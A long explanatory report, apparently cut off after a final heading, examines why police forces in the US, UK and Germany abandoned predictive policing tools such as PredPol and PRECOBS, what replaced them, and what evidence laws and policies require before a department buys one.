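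Palo Alto and Mountain View explained why they had stopped using PredPol only in February 2019, after Motherboard published a list of the company's customers. Levitsky asked both departments about the software for *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software*. Palo Alto had tried it from 2013 to 2015 and had not found it "particularly effective". Mountain View had subscribed from late 2013 until June 2018, with mixed results.

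The Next Web's *Predictive policing AI is a bigger scam than psychic detectives* reported in July 2019 that Palo Alto's programme was "finally being shuttered". It quoted the department's spokeswoman, Janine de la Vega, as saying, "We didn't get any value out of it." But she had told Levitsky five months earlier that the police had not used the software since 2015. Some of the departments that appeared to abandon the software in 2019 had stopped using it earlier, and reporters only found out that year.

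The same reporting makes protest an unlikely reason. Mountain View's mayor, her predecessor and a Palo Alto councilwoman all told Levitsky that they had never heard of PredPol, so residents probably weren't pressing the police to drop it. Palo Alto's council had approved the purchase in January 2013 as part of a $105,397 bundle of police equipment, on a list of items that it passes without discussion. The city's report called the product "crime prevention software" and did not name the company.

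Price does not explain Mountain View's decision well either. The city paid $12,500 for the first year and $14,000 a year after that. In January 2018, five months before it cancelled the software, the department hired its own crime analyst, who must have cost several times as much. An analyst does more than choose places to patrol, but the department was evidently willing to pay for help with crime data.

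Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, complained that the software "wasn't telling anything" they didn't know, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The forecasts may still have been fairly accurate. PredPol's boxes hardly moved from day to day in the Los Angeles trial, and an officer who has worked a district for years will already know most such places.

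### Officers who saw nothing happen

Burbank began using forecasts in late 2014. Commanders required officers to spend about 15 minutes in each of up to three forecast boxes per shift, at most about 6 percent of its 12 hours and 20 minutes. Officers objected that the boxes covered obvious places, or silly ones such as the police station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police push back against using crime-prediction technology to deploy officers* (2016). People often report crimes at the station, so the records presumably listed it as the address.

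In June 2016, the police union surveyed 118 sworn employees. About three-quarters said that morale was low or extremely low, and dozens asked the department to hire more officers and rely less on the software. Management then made the boxes optional. The officers had many other grievances, and this one was probably the easiest to resolve.

Even without the union's complaints, officers would probably have lost faith in the boxes. Suppose that 2 percent of boxes have a crime at some point during a shift, which would be a respectable hit rate. An officer who spends 15 minutes in a box would be there when it happened about once in 2,500 visits. At three boxes a shift, that is one crime in more than 800 shifts, or several years of work. If the visits deterred burglars, the officer would never see that. So officers would find the boxes pointless whether or not they worked, and only someone comparing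 crime figures could tell whether they did.

The officers' time also cost more than the licence. Burbank paid about $41 a day for the software. If ten officers each spent 45 minutes a day in boxes, at $60 an hour, their time would have cost $450 a day.

Burbank's police chief, Scott LaChasse, still believed in forecasting. But the analyst who ran the programme had left for another job, and LaChasse put off deciding its future until he had filled the post.

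Elgin's officers had similar doubts, which their chief recorded in her 2019 thesis, but the city kept PredPol for at least seven months afterward. The Markup confirmed with the police that forecasts ran from 16 February 2018 to 14 July 2020, and found that 58 percent of the city's public housing was in the areas the software targeted most. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the deputy chief complained about bias, whereas the officers had complained that the forecasts told them little.

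The reasons a department gives may depend on who asks. Elgin's deputy chief talked about bias to reporters who were investigating bias. Two years later, Plainfield's captain talked about accuracy to reporters from the same organisation who were investigating accuracy. Both men may have been sincere, but neither interview shows which reason mattered most when the department cancelled.

### Kent: good forecasts and no visible drop in crime

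Kent had better evidence than any American customer that the forecasts were accurate. In the founders' own test, the software had forecast crime more accurately than the force's analyst in both districts tested. Kent still let its contract lapse in March 2018, after five years.

The force had started with a four-month trial in the north of the county in December 2012, during which street violence fell by 6 percent. The software went county-wide in April 2013, and crime rose in its first year. Police said then that officers had not known how to use it, according to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*. That may be true, but a force can't find out whether the software works if it credits the software when crime falls and blames the training when crime rises.

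One night in Medway persuaded many officers that the software worked. A sergeant sent his constables to places it had picked, even where their local knowledge suggested otherwise. They found a mother and child who had both been sexually assaulted, and later arrested a suspect nearby, according to KentOnline. But officers who spend five years visiting such places will sometimes come across a serious crime, as they would on ordinary patrols.

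Superintendent John Phillips said in 2018 that the software was good at forecasting where crime would happen, but that it was hard to show that the police had reduced crime with that information, according to the BBC. He also cited a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses. KentOnline reported that a review of cost and effectiveness had informed the decision. The chairman of the county's Police Federation, which represents officers, had found the software "really useful" as an inspector, but said officers now had less time to use it because crime was rising and resources were shrinking. Milpitas had run into the same problem four years earlier.

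Kent found no effect, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Even in a large Los Angeles division, the software might have prevented only about nine more crimes a year than a simple weekly map, and no force could detect so small a difference in its annual statistics. Phillips was asked to justify £100,000 a year with a number he had no practical way of obtaining. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called Kent a "customer on pause".

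### PRECOBS and the German burglary wave

German police bought forecasting software to deal with burglary, which rose steeply between 2007 and 2014. PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), made by a company in Oberhausen, forecasts only the further burglaries that tend to follow a first one nearby, which is roughly what the aftershock term in PredPol's formula does. For each new burglary, the software looks for signs of a professional in details such as how the burglar got in and what he took. It raises an alarm if it finds them and the area has a history of repeat burglaries. If a police operator accepts the alarm, patrols concentrate on a circle with a radius of 500 metres, usually for seven days.

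Bavaria tested PRECOBS in Munich and Middle Franconia from October 2014. Burglaries fell by between 17.5 and 42 percent in some areas. According to the Bavarian state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), the interior minister said in June 2015 that PRECOBS had made an important contribution and that the state would permanently acquire it or similar software.

Neighbouring Baden-Württemberg started its own pilot in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe that October and paid the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg to evaluate it. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, report that the first evaluation found some encouraging signs but no clear answer. The police used the software until the licence expired in December 2016, and stopped partly because the results were inconclusive and any effect was likely to be moderate. Among the places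 that dropped forecasting software, Baden-Württemberg is where an independent test most clearly influenced the decision. Bavaria bought the same product based on a fall in burglary.

The state tested PRECOBS again from August 2017 to June 2018. In October 2017, during that second test, the state's data protection commissioner cited the first evaluation and announced that the software had hardly any positive effects (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Big Data bei der Polizei?* (2017)).

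The second test included an experiment. Whenever an operator accepted an alarm, a web page decided by chance whether to send it to the local police or keep it silent. Gerstner and Dohse then counted the alarms that no further burglary followed within the circle:

| Who raised the alarm | No further burglary, alarm sent | No further burglary, alarm kept silent |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 82% | 67% |
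| An operator, for a burglary just outside the software's zones | 73% | 84% |

Patrols seemed to help after the software's alarms and to make things worse after the operators', and chance could explain both differences.

Gerstner and Dohse then adjusted for other influences and estimated that sending an alarm prevented 0.29 further burglaries on average, a statistically significant effect. Silent alarms were followed by about 0.42 further burglaries each. But one thing the researchers adjusted for was how much time police spent in the area, which sending the alarm was meant to change. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can bring back the bias that randomisation removes, so the unadjusted comparison is safer, and it was inconclusive.

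Officers in Stuttgart spent about 79 hours on each alarm, and those in Karlsruhe about 31. If we take the effect at face value and assume both cities achieved the average, preventing one burglary took roughly 270 officer hours in Stuttgart and 107 in Karlsruhe. The extra time would be somewhat less, because police also patrol more after burglaries that raise no alarm.

Recorded home burglaries in Germany fell while researchers were testing the software, from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017. They fell in every state, whether or not its police used such software. In Karlsruhe's police district, there were about 45 percent fewer burglaries in the winter of the second test than in the winter of the first. As a result, the software produced fewer alarms, police had less reason to pay for them, and there was too little data to evaluate them.

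Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe dropped PRECOBS even though some of them liked it. The two operators and two senior detectives whom the researchers interviewed valued it, mainly for its quick overview of recent burglaries. The operators thought that patrol officers accepted instructions more readily when they were backed by an alarm. Both detectives mentioned the cost. The technology policy think tank interface came to a similar view of the German systems. It found it almost impossible to show that they prevented crime, but thought the software had enough other uses to be worth pursuing with care. It saw no intrusion on civil rights, because the systems used only data about places.

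The Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft stopped using PRECOBS in 2020 because the software no longer met the growing demands of its crime analysts, according to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch also reports that the three cantons with PRECOBS were far from the best performers on burglary. Three cantons are too few to prove anything, but their results give police no reason to return to the software.

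### Santa Cruz banned what it had already dropped

On 23 June 2020, four weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the Santa Cruz city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was based, was the first US city to do so. Nearly 400 residents had signed a petition for the ban, and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union heard no one speak against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

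The police had already stopped using the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. He thought that forecasts could have helped if officers had used them to work with residents to solve problems, but that the department had used them "to do purely enforcement", which led to conflict. He objected to what officers did in the boxes, and that objection would have applied to any map. The mayor, Justin Cummings, objected to the data, telling the council that biased policing would produce biased forecasts.

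Mills backed a ban "until such time that it can be peer reviewed and scientifically proven", KQED reported. PredPol's founders had already run a peer-reviewed trial, but there was no convincing test by people without a stake in the company.

PredPol supported the ordinance too. The council can allow the technology again if it passes new legislation and finds that the technology cannot perpetuate bias, and MacDonald was confident that his product already met the conditions. The ACLU's lawyer called the same ban "ironclad". The lawyer's description was probably more accurate, because no one has a complete count of crime against which to check a forecast for bias.

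### Pasco County and the people on the list

Pasco County, north of Tampa, ran a programme that was much closer to Operation LASER's list than to PredPol's map. Chris Nocco made it his signature initiative after becoming sheriff in 2011. Deputies used data to pick out people they thought likely to offend and repeatedly went to their homes. In September 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that at least one in ten of the targets were under 18. A former deputy described the aim as making people's lives miserable "until they move or sue".

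That November the newspaper reported that the office was also using school grades and histories of abuse to predict which children might become criminals, and had listed 420 of them. The data came from the school district under a twenty-year-old agreement. In 2021 a family sued, alleging that deputies had harassed them after the office flagged their son. The two sides settled in December 2024. Nocco remained sheriff until 2026, when he resigned to run for the state senate.

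The lawsuit was possible because the programme had identifiable victims, such as families who could tell a judge about deputies' repeated visits. Someone whom police stop inside a PredPol box has no way of knowing that the box was there, and the officer may have been there for another reason. The Markup asked 37 departments whether any arrest had come directly from one of the company's forecasts, and none could name such an arrest. Neither the defence lawyers' national association nor the prosecutors' could recall such a case going to trial.

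### Which causes fit the dates?

The pandemic and the protests of 2020 came too late to explain most of these decisions. Of the nine place-based programmes in the table, police had dropped or relaxed seven by the end of June 2018. Los Angeles, the only department here known to have blamed the pandemic, gave up PredPol nearly six weeks before George Floyd's murder. Elgin's forecasts stopped seven weeks after the murder, so politics may have mattered there, but its officers had been complaining since at least 2019. The summer of 2020 did lead to a law against returning to predictive policing.

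Published research had little influence outside Baden-Württemberg. RAND reported in 2014 that Shreveport's forecast maps had made no detectable difference. Two years later, Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* found little evidence that the products lived up to their claims, and found that officers resisted even low-risk predictions. Elgin still began forecasting in 2018. Departments relied mostly on their own experience with the software, which taught them very little because a small city cannot detect a small effect in its own figures.

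Almost every department complained of a lack of visible benefit, but that had been true from the first month, so it cannot explain why a department left in one year and not another. Departments usually left when they faced a new bill. Milpitas left before it had to pay with its own money. Baden-Württemberg stopped when its licence ran out and Kent when its contract did, much as Chicago's scores ended with a federal grant. The sums were small by police standards, but someone had to approve them, and that person would naturally ask what the department had got for the money.

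Departments also gave up the software partly because its supporters had left. Burbank's analyst had moved on, and Santa Cruz had a new chief. In Plainfield, the sergeant whose testimonial appeared on PredPol's website retired in 2018. Los Angeles had replaced Charlie Beck, who had promoted forecasting from the start. Their successors might have kept the software if it had shown good results, but without those its use depended on someone's enthusiasm.

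These explanations all come from departments that dropped the software and said why. At least 38 US agencies were still receiving PredPol's forecasts at some point between 2018 and 2021, and many of them presumably also had unimpressed officers and no results. They may have stayed because the chief liked the product or because nobody got round to cancelling. Without accounts from those agencies, the causes above are plausible but not proven.

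Public pressure mattered more where police kept lists of people. New Orleans ended its arrangement with Palantir within two weeks of a press investigation, Los Angeles suspended its list of chronic offenders after a hearing, and Pasco County had to settle a lawsuit. Chicago was the exception, keeping its list through five years of criticism and ending it only when the grant ran out.

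## Did predictive policing go away?

Police forces still send officers to places that software picks out, although PredPol has closed. The Los Angeles police still work from computer-drawn crime maps, the company that hired PredPol's engineers sells a rival product, and the British government is paying for a national crime map that it wants in use by 2030. US Border Patrol units now choose individual drivers for local police to stop, which none of the city programmes did.

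### From PredPol to ResourceRouter

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, when about 38 cities used its software, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In August 2023 Ralph Clark, chief executive of the gunshot-detection company SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), told investors that it was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica. SoundThinking planned to move Geolitica's customers to its own "patrol management" product. "We have already hired their engineering team," Clark said, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023). Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking acquired some of its intellectual property but said it had bought no crime prediction code.

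SoundThinking had little need for the code, because it had owned a forecasting program, HunchLab, since 2018. HunchLab became ResourceRouter, which estimates from a department's records where crime is most likely during a shift and assigns officers short patrols there. When the company bought HunchLab, it advertised forecasting as an add-on to its gunshot sensors and claimed the combination could "update predictive models and patrol missions in real time".

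More than 100 US police agencies had ties to ShotSpotter at the time of the Geolitica deal. It is unclear how many of them use ResourceRouter today, or how many of Geolitica's customers moved to it. EFF warned that when a company bundles its products, a city that buys one can end up with several that its elected officials never properly examined. The way Palo Alto bought PredPol makes that a reasonable worry. SoundThinking has since added weapons detection by buying SafePointe.

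HunchLab went through a published field trial in Philadelphia, with inconclusive results, before SoundThinking owned it. SoundThinking now sells it as ResourceRouter, so a department buying it should ask for a newer test.

### Los Angeles after 2020

In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the Los Angeles Police Department launched Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. Its officers explained the approach in a guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). Analysts in each division look for neighbourhoods that have had crime and little community engagement in the past year. These become Neighborhood Engagement Areas, where officers are supposed to patrol and also work with residents and businesses on the causes of crime.

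The analysts use heat maps to find clusters of crime. One common method, kernel density estimation, turns each past crime into a small hill on the map, highest at the spot where the crime happened. The program adds the hills together and colours the map by height. Unlike PredPol's formula, this method gives recent crimes no more weight than older ones, though an analyst can limit the map to recent crimes.

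Much of this resembles Operation LASER, whose analysts also drew zones around clusters on a density map. The department still records officers' locations automatically so that commanders can check whether officers spend enough time in the target areas. It also still holds commanders to account at CompStat meetings and uses Palantir. It has dropped the list of chronic offenders and PredPol's aftershock formula, though losing the formula probably made very little difference. Commanders now have to answer for public sentiment as well as crime, and Hackman and colleagues write that the two are equally important.

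The guide limits analysts to "only" the type, location, date and time, and day of the week of each crime, but the same list also allows anything else that an investigation or operation needs, such as details of a suspect or vehicle. That exception is so broad that an auditor would struggle to show that anyone had broken the rule.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues on its site Architecture of Surveillance that the department renamed and reorganised LASER, and still uses data to decide which people and places to target. The coalition is largely right about places, but its case about people is weaker because the department ended LASER's points system.

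The department does not appear to have published a test of the new approach before adopting it. Officers must assess each project afterwards, using measures such as calls for service, recorded incidents and public perceptions. Those measures cannot separate a project's effect from everything else that affects crime, the same problem the inspector general ran into in 2019. Hackman and colleagues credit the department's regional operations centres with a significant fall in violent crime over three years, and report that commanders thought daily conference calls were one of the main reasons. The centres may have reduced crime, but the guide gives no comparison that would show it.

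The same officers assured readers that anyone could download the city's crime data and analyse it themselves. In June 2026 SpotCrime (2026), a company that turns police data into maps and alerts, complained that the department had removed block-level locations from its public data while changing to a new records system. SpotCrime isn't a neutral source, because its business depends on the data. But without locations, outsiders can't check whether the engagement areas are where the crime is, or repeat the kind of analysis that The Markup did in Plainfield.

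### Britain's national crime map

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but forecasting did not disappear from British policing. In 2025, Amnesty International counted at least 33 UK forces that had used predictive tools. That figure includes forces that had since stopped, so it doesn't show how many were still forecasting.

In August 2025 the UK government asked researchers and companies to build an interactive crime map for England and Wales, with £4 million in initial funding, prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. According to the government's press release, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025), AI would help combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. In an endorsement included in the release, Tracey Burley, who runs the charity St Giles, warned that certain communities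 risked unfair profiling.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, commissioned four initial projects, according to its *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* A University of Leeds team has published the most informative results. In *What are we measuring?*, Davies, Birks and Smith divided the map into hexagons, counted past crimes in each and marked the ones with the most. This produces an ordinary hot spot map, which doesn't require AI.

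The team first tested the method's settings on three years of public data on violence and sexual offences in West Yorkshire. With small hexagons and short histories, the hot spots captured more crime in fewer places but changed more from month to month. Police patrols can move as the hot spots change, but improving a badly run bar takes months, so that work needs hot spots that last that long.

They then estimated how much crime a national programme could prevent:

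1. They used past data to pick the hexagons that police would have targeted before the final year began.
2. They checked how much of the final year's crime fell inside those hexagons.
3. They assumed that police would cut it by a percentage taken from earlier research. This was 15 percent for targeted patrols and 35 percent for problem-oriented policing, in which officers work out why a place attracts crime and try to remove the cause.

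The table shows the national results for 420 hexagons under the 35 percent assumption. Dividing each result by 0.35 gives the approximate share of crime in those hexagons.

| Type of crime | Estimated national fall | Share inside the hexagons |
|---|---|---|
| Knife crime | about 2.5% | 7% |
| Antisocial behaviour | about 2.5% | 7% |
| Retail crime | about 6% | 17% |
| Street crime | about 14% | 40% |

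The government wants to halve knife crime within a decade. Even if police prevented every knife crime in the 420 hexagons, the national total would fall by only about 7 percent. If patrols had the 15 percent effect, it would fall by about 1 percent. Targeting more hexagons would help, but each additional hexagon contains less crime than the last. Toby Davies told police and researchers at an April 2026 webinar that hot spot policing was valuable but could not halve knife crime alone, according to N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Hotspot Policing* (2026).

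PredPol's customers never got an estimate like this from anyone independent of the company. The estimate still leaves out two things a police force would want to know. The 35 percent is an assumption, so the exercise tests the map but not the effect of the policing. The public crime data also give only the month of each crime, according to Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025), the project's demonstration tool. A sergeant can't use a map built from them to decide which shift to cover, although better timing was the strongest argument for forecasting.

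Safer Streets reports on its blog that antisocial behaviour in West Yorkshire seemed to become more concentrated every winter, but closer analysis showed that it had not. The pattern probably appeared because there are fewer incidents in winter. An AI program trained to find concentrations could easily learn false patterns like this.

Another of the projects uses more unusual data. IDSB's *Data-driven insights for Safer Streets* (2025) describes a platform, led by Adam Joinson's team, that covers every neighbourhood in England and relates crime to weather, buildings, demographics and local online discussion. A buyer should ask whether the online posts improve the forecasts once the program already includes each neighbourhood's crime figures from last year.

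UKRI launched a £50 million second phase on 14 April 2026 (Science & Technology in Policing, *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*), the same month the prototypes were due. The money covers five areas of research, including an "AI-powered national crime map" at street level. Local pilots will aim to cut the crimes they target by 30 percent. In July, UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* listed three outputs from the first 27 projects, which covered violence against women as well as crime mapping. The outputs were a dashboard about safety in parks, a training tool for officers and a study of AI chatbots' role in abuse, and did not include a national forecasting map.

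Police are already using simpler maps. The UK government has put £26 million into knife crime hot spots in 27 police force areas, which account for 90 percent of knife crime in England and Wales. Several forces said at the April webinar that they had lost crime analysts after recent funding changes. Without analysts, a force will find it harder to tell whether a new map is better than its old one.

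### Scores for people in Britain

British plans also include forecasts about individuals. The Ministry of Justice reportedly began a "Homicide Prevention Project" and later gave it a blander name about sharing data to improve risk assessment, according to *Police.AI*, published by the security think tank RUSI. RUSI describes predictive analytics as a rapidly expanding use of AI in policing. Forces use it to forecast demand, manage the risk of domestic abuse and find links in intelligence. UK Research and Innovation wants tools by 2030 that help identify people at risk of being drawn into knife crime, as attackers or victims.

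In June 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed a "scoring system" to help police and social services decide which teenagers to help first. They used more than 200,000 police records from Cambridgeshire and linked two people whenever both were suspects in the same crime. Among suspects aged 10 to 18, the 5 percent with the most links were almost five times as likely to carry knives as the average suspect in that age group.

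Chicago's first list also scored people by their links to others in police records. The Cambridge team found that nearly 60 percent of young people with knife injuries were suspects in another offence, and this overlap between victims and suspects fits the Chicago evidence. But the links come from police suspicion, and one incident can create many of them. If officers record nine suspects in one fight, each gains eight links, and the top 5 percent typically have more than seven. Group violence would therefore raise both a teenager's score and the outcome the score is meant to predict. Before any force used the scores, researchers would need to calculate them from one period and check them against crimes in a later one. The Cambridge team wants the study repeated in big cities.

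When the government announced a national centre for AI in policing in January 2026, it said the centre would ensure "robust testing" and offer approved tools to all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). The centre, PoliceAI, opened on 10 June with £75 million over three years. One good trial would serve every force, so the centre could solve a testing problem that no small US department could afford to solve, but only if it publishes its results, including unfavourable ones.

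In September 2026, Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* that five East Midlands forces were leaving a Palantir data pilot after the regional unit running it decided not to take it forward. Twelve of the 43 forces had been involved with Palantir's software. The company's tools for British police do more than forecast, and Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes some under development that would help investigators analyse mobile phone data. The East Midlands decision is therefore a setback for Palantir but weak evidence that police are retreating from forecasting. Other forces would learn more from the decision if the regional unit published the pilot's findings.

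### The Border Patrol chooses drivers

In November 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious, according to CBS News' summary of the findings, *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. Agents can then ask local police to stop the car. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that the agency hid some of the cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and could also search plate data from other agencies and private companies.

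The following September, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that some units also look at people's finances. It said the units are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams and found that local police stop people not suspected of a specific crime. The reporters identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican border.

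Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes a Montana case in which an analyst saw financial activity he associated with drug trafficking, checked a man's criminal history and passed the information to the state highway patrol. An officer stopped the man, citing an obstructed number plate. Police charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing marijuana they found in the vehicle with intent to distribute it.

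These units are harder to check than PredPol or the Chicago list. PredPol worked from reported crimes, and Chicago's scores from arrests and shootings. The Border Patrol also draws on lawful behaviour, such as a long drive or a pattern of payments. It targets a particular driver on a particular day, which is closer to searching for crimes already under way than to forecasting them. The stated reason for a stop can also hide the real one. Lawyers call it parallel construction when police build a second, ordinary-looking trail of evidence to conceal where an investigation began.

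A low base rate is a serious problem for any system that watches so many people. Suppose that 100 of every million drivers are carrying drugs, and that an algorithm catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,100 drivers, and more than 99 percent of them would have no drugs. Analysts may narrow the list a great deal before they call the police, but nobody outside the agency knows by how much.

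Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, has published no test of the system. It says it does not discuss its methods or data sources, and it would not tell 404 Media which financial records it examines or whether it gets warrants for them. A spokesperson said only that the teams use "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* reported that the agency stood to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance, including more AI.

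Private companies advertise similar flagging to police, according to the ACLU of Maine, so local departments could do the same without federal help.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. If a search finds drugs and leads to a prosecution, a defence lawyer may uncover the reason for the stop, but a driver whose search finds nothing goes home believing the number plate was the reason. The agency could measure its accuracy by recording every stop it requests and comparing how often the resulting searches find contraband with how often searches in ordinary traffic stops do.

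## What evidence must a department see before it buys?

Early buyers of predictive policing software rarely had to show anyone that it worked. Fresno's council approved PredPol on the day the police asked for it, Palo Alto's approved it in a batch of items passed without discussion, and New Orleans accepted Palantir's software as a gift. The main exceptions were departments with the larger federal research grants, such as Shreveport's, which had to work with evaluators.

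Evidence that the tools are accurate or effective is still limited, according to *Predictive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), a primer for police. Governments have written many rules since the first purchases, but most require only disclosure or safeguards:

| Rule | Who must follow it | Must they show that the tool works? |
|---|---|---|
| US city surveillance ordinances | Police in cities that have passed one | No, but the council must weigh costs and benefits |
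| US Justice Department report (2024) | Nobody, since it is advice | No |
| White House memo (2025) | Federal agencies | Partly, by testing it and comparing it with current practice |
| EU ban on scoring people by profiling alone | Police and companies in the EU | No, since proof would not make the tool legal |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Makers and users of some person-based tools | Accuracy only |
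| UK equality and data protection law | All UK forces | Fairness, but not less crime |
| UK transparency standard for algorithms | Forces in England and Wales, voluntarily | No |

### American rules

Since 2016, more than a dozen US cities and counties have passed ordinances that require police to get council approval before acquiring surveillance technology. Oakland's 2018 ordinance is among the strictest. The police must publish a report on the technology's likely effects, including any available figures on how well it has worked elsewhere. The council may approve it only after deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.

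A sceptical council could use the ordinance's condition on cheaper alternatives to demand a comparison between PredPol and an ordinary hot spot map, which costs less. But the ordinance leaves the decision to the council's judgement, so a council that believed the vendor's figures would also have complied. The ordinance covers technology that handles information about individuals or groups, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't apply to map boxes drawn from the type, place and time of past crimes. Oakland settled that question in 2021 by banning predictive policing.

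New York City's 2020 law is weaker than laws that require a council vote. It only requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. Even a law like this would have made it harder for New Orleans to use Palantir's software for six years without the council president knowing.

The federal government influences local police mainly through grants. In January 2024, seven members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that departments would not use it in discriminatory ways, as Thomas (2024) reports in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*. They also wanted an audit of past grants. Their condition for funding covered only discrimination, so a department could have met it with software that was ineffective.

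That December the Department of Justice published a report on AI in criminal justice with a chapter on predictive policing. President Biden had ordered it in a 2022 executive order on policing, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, still considers the report valuable, but local departments are free to ignore it. The council has also set up a task force, in a partnership that RAND (2026) describes, to develop standards for AI in criminal justice, but these will be advisory too.

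The strongest American evidence requirement applies only to federal agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, covered AI that federal agencies build, use or buy. According to Thomas, agencies had to test a range of predictive policing tools independently and under realistic conditions, and weigh their costs and benefits.

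Brookings notes that the Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept much of it, including testing before use. OMB's new memo applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Some law enforcement uses qualify, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. An agency must compare the tool's expected benefits with its existing way of working, a comparison PredPol's customers needed.

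Under the memo, though, agencies can support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of numbers. They can also skip the requirements for small, short pilots, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements that would seriously impede critical operations.

The Border Patrol belongs to a federal agency, so the memo probably covers its system for flagging drivers. The agency could argue that officers base each stop on a traffic offence they observed, not on the algorithm. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance and must be ready to show the documents to OMB. The Border Patrol may therefore have tested its system without the public seeing the results.

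### The European Union's ban and its limits

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban applies regardless of a system's accuracy, so a successful trial does not make a banned system legal.

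The word "solely" is open to dispute. Chicago's commanders could use a high risk score as one of ten criteria for choosing whom to prosecute. A European force that did the same might say it had not relied on profiling alone. Its system would then probably count as high-risk, as would a tool that forecasts who will become a victim.

Makers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, state how accurate they are, and design them so that people can oversee them. This would produce better evidence than most early buyers got. But they don't have to show that a system beats a simpler one, or that police who use it reduce crime. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

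The EU AI Act's ban does not cover place-based forecasts, and its high-risk duties mostly don't either. Baden-Württemberg chose to pay for an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, but the Act would not require the next buyer of a similar product to commission one.

### Britain's rejected ban

A House of Lords inquiry found in 2022 that UK police were using algorithms without thoroughly examining whether they worked, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*. In Bristol, for example, the city council and local police built models that gave adults and children risk scores, then shut down two of them after years of use because the scores were inaccurate, according to *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), published by the civil liberties group Liberty. The system held data on more than 90 percent of Bristol's population.

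In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed a new clause in the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned police in England and Wales from using automated systems to assess the risk that people or groups would offend. According to Hansard, the clause would also have barred them from predicting crimes by assessing the "past criminal behaviour" of people or groups, which might have ruled out even a computer-drawn map of past crimes. Banning such maps would have affected far more forces than banning the scoring of individuals. Computer Weekly reported that Amnesty International found 32 forces that had used forecasts of places and 11 that had used forecasts about people.

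MPs debated the clause and more than 100 others on 18 June. The policing minister, Diana Johnson, had time to respond to only some of them and did not mention this one. According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the bill became law on 29 April 2026 without the ban.

In January 2026 Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a milder rule in the House of Lords. It would have required police to disclose any algorithm that might affect people's rights, using the government's transparency standard. The College of Policing already expects forces to do this, but the law doesn't require it. Lord Katz, speaking for the government, opposed the change, arguing that the entries were too technical for the public and that full disclosure could compromise police tactics, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

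Katz said that under existing law forces should be able to show that their tools are necessary, proportionate and fair. The Court of Appeal enforced the fairness requirement in 2020, when it ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. A court might one day also require evidence that a forecasting tool works, because a tool that doesn't work is hard to call necessary.

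In a letter the following month, *Crime and Policing Bill*, Katz (2026) promised that PoliceAI, the new national centre, would ensure that tools are "rigorously tested before operational use". He did not specify what the tools would have to outperform. Cardoso wants the government to go further and fund new technology only for forces that can show it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. That would require stronger proof than any rule in the table.

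### Testing the map before signing

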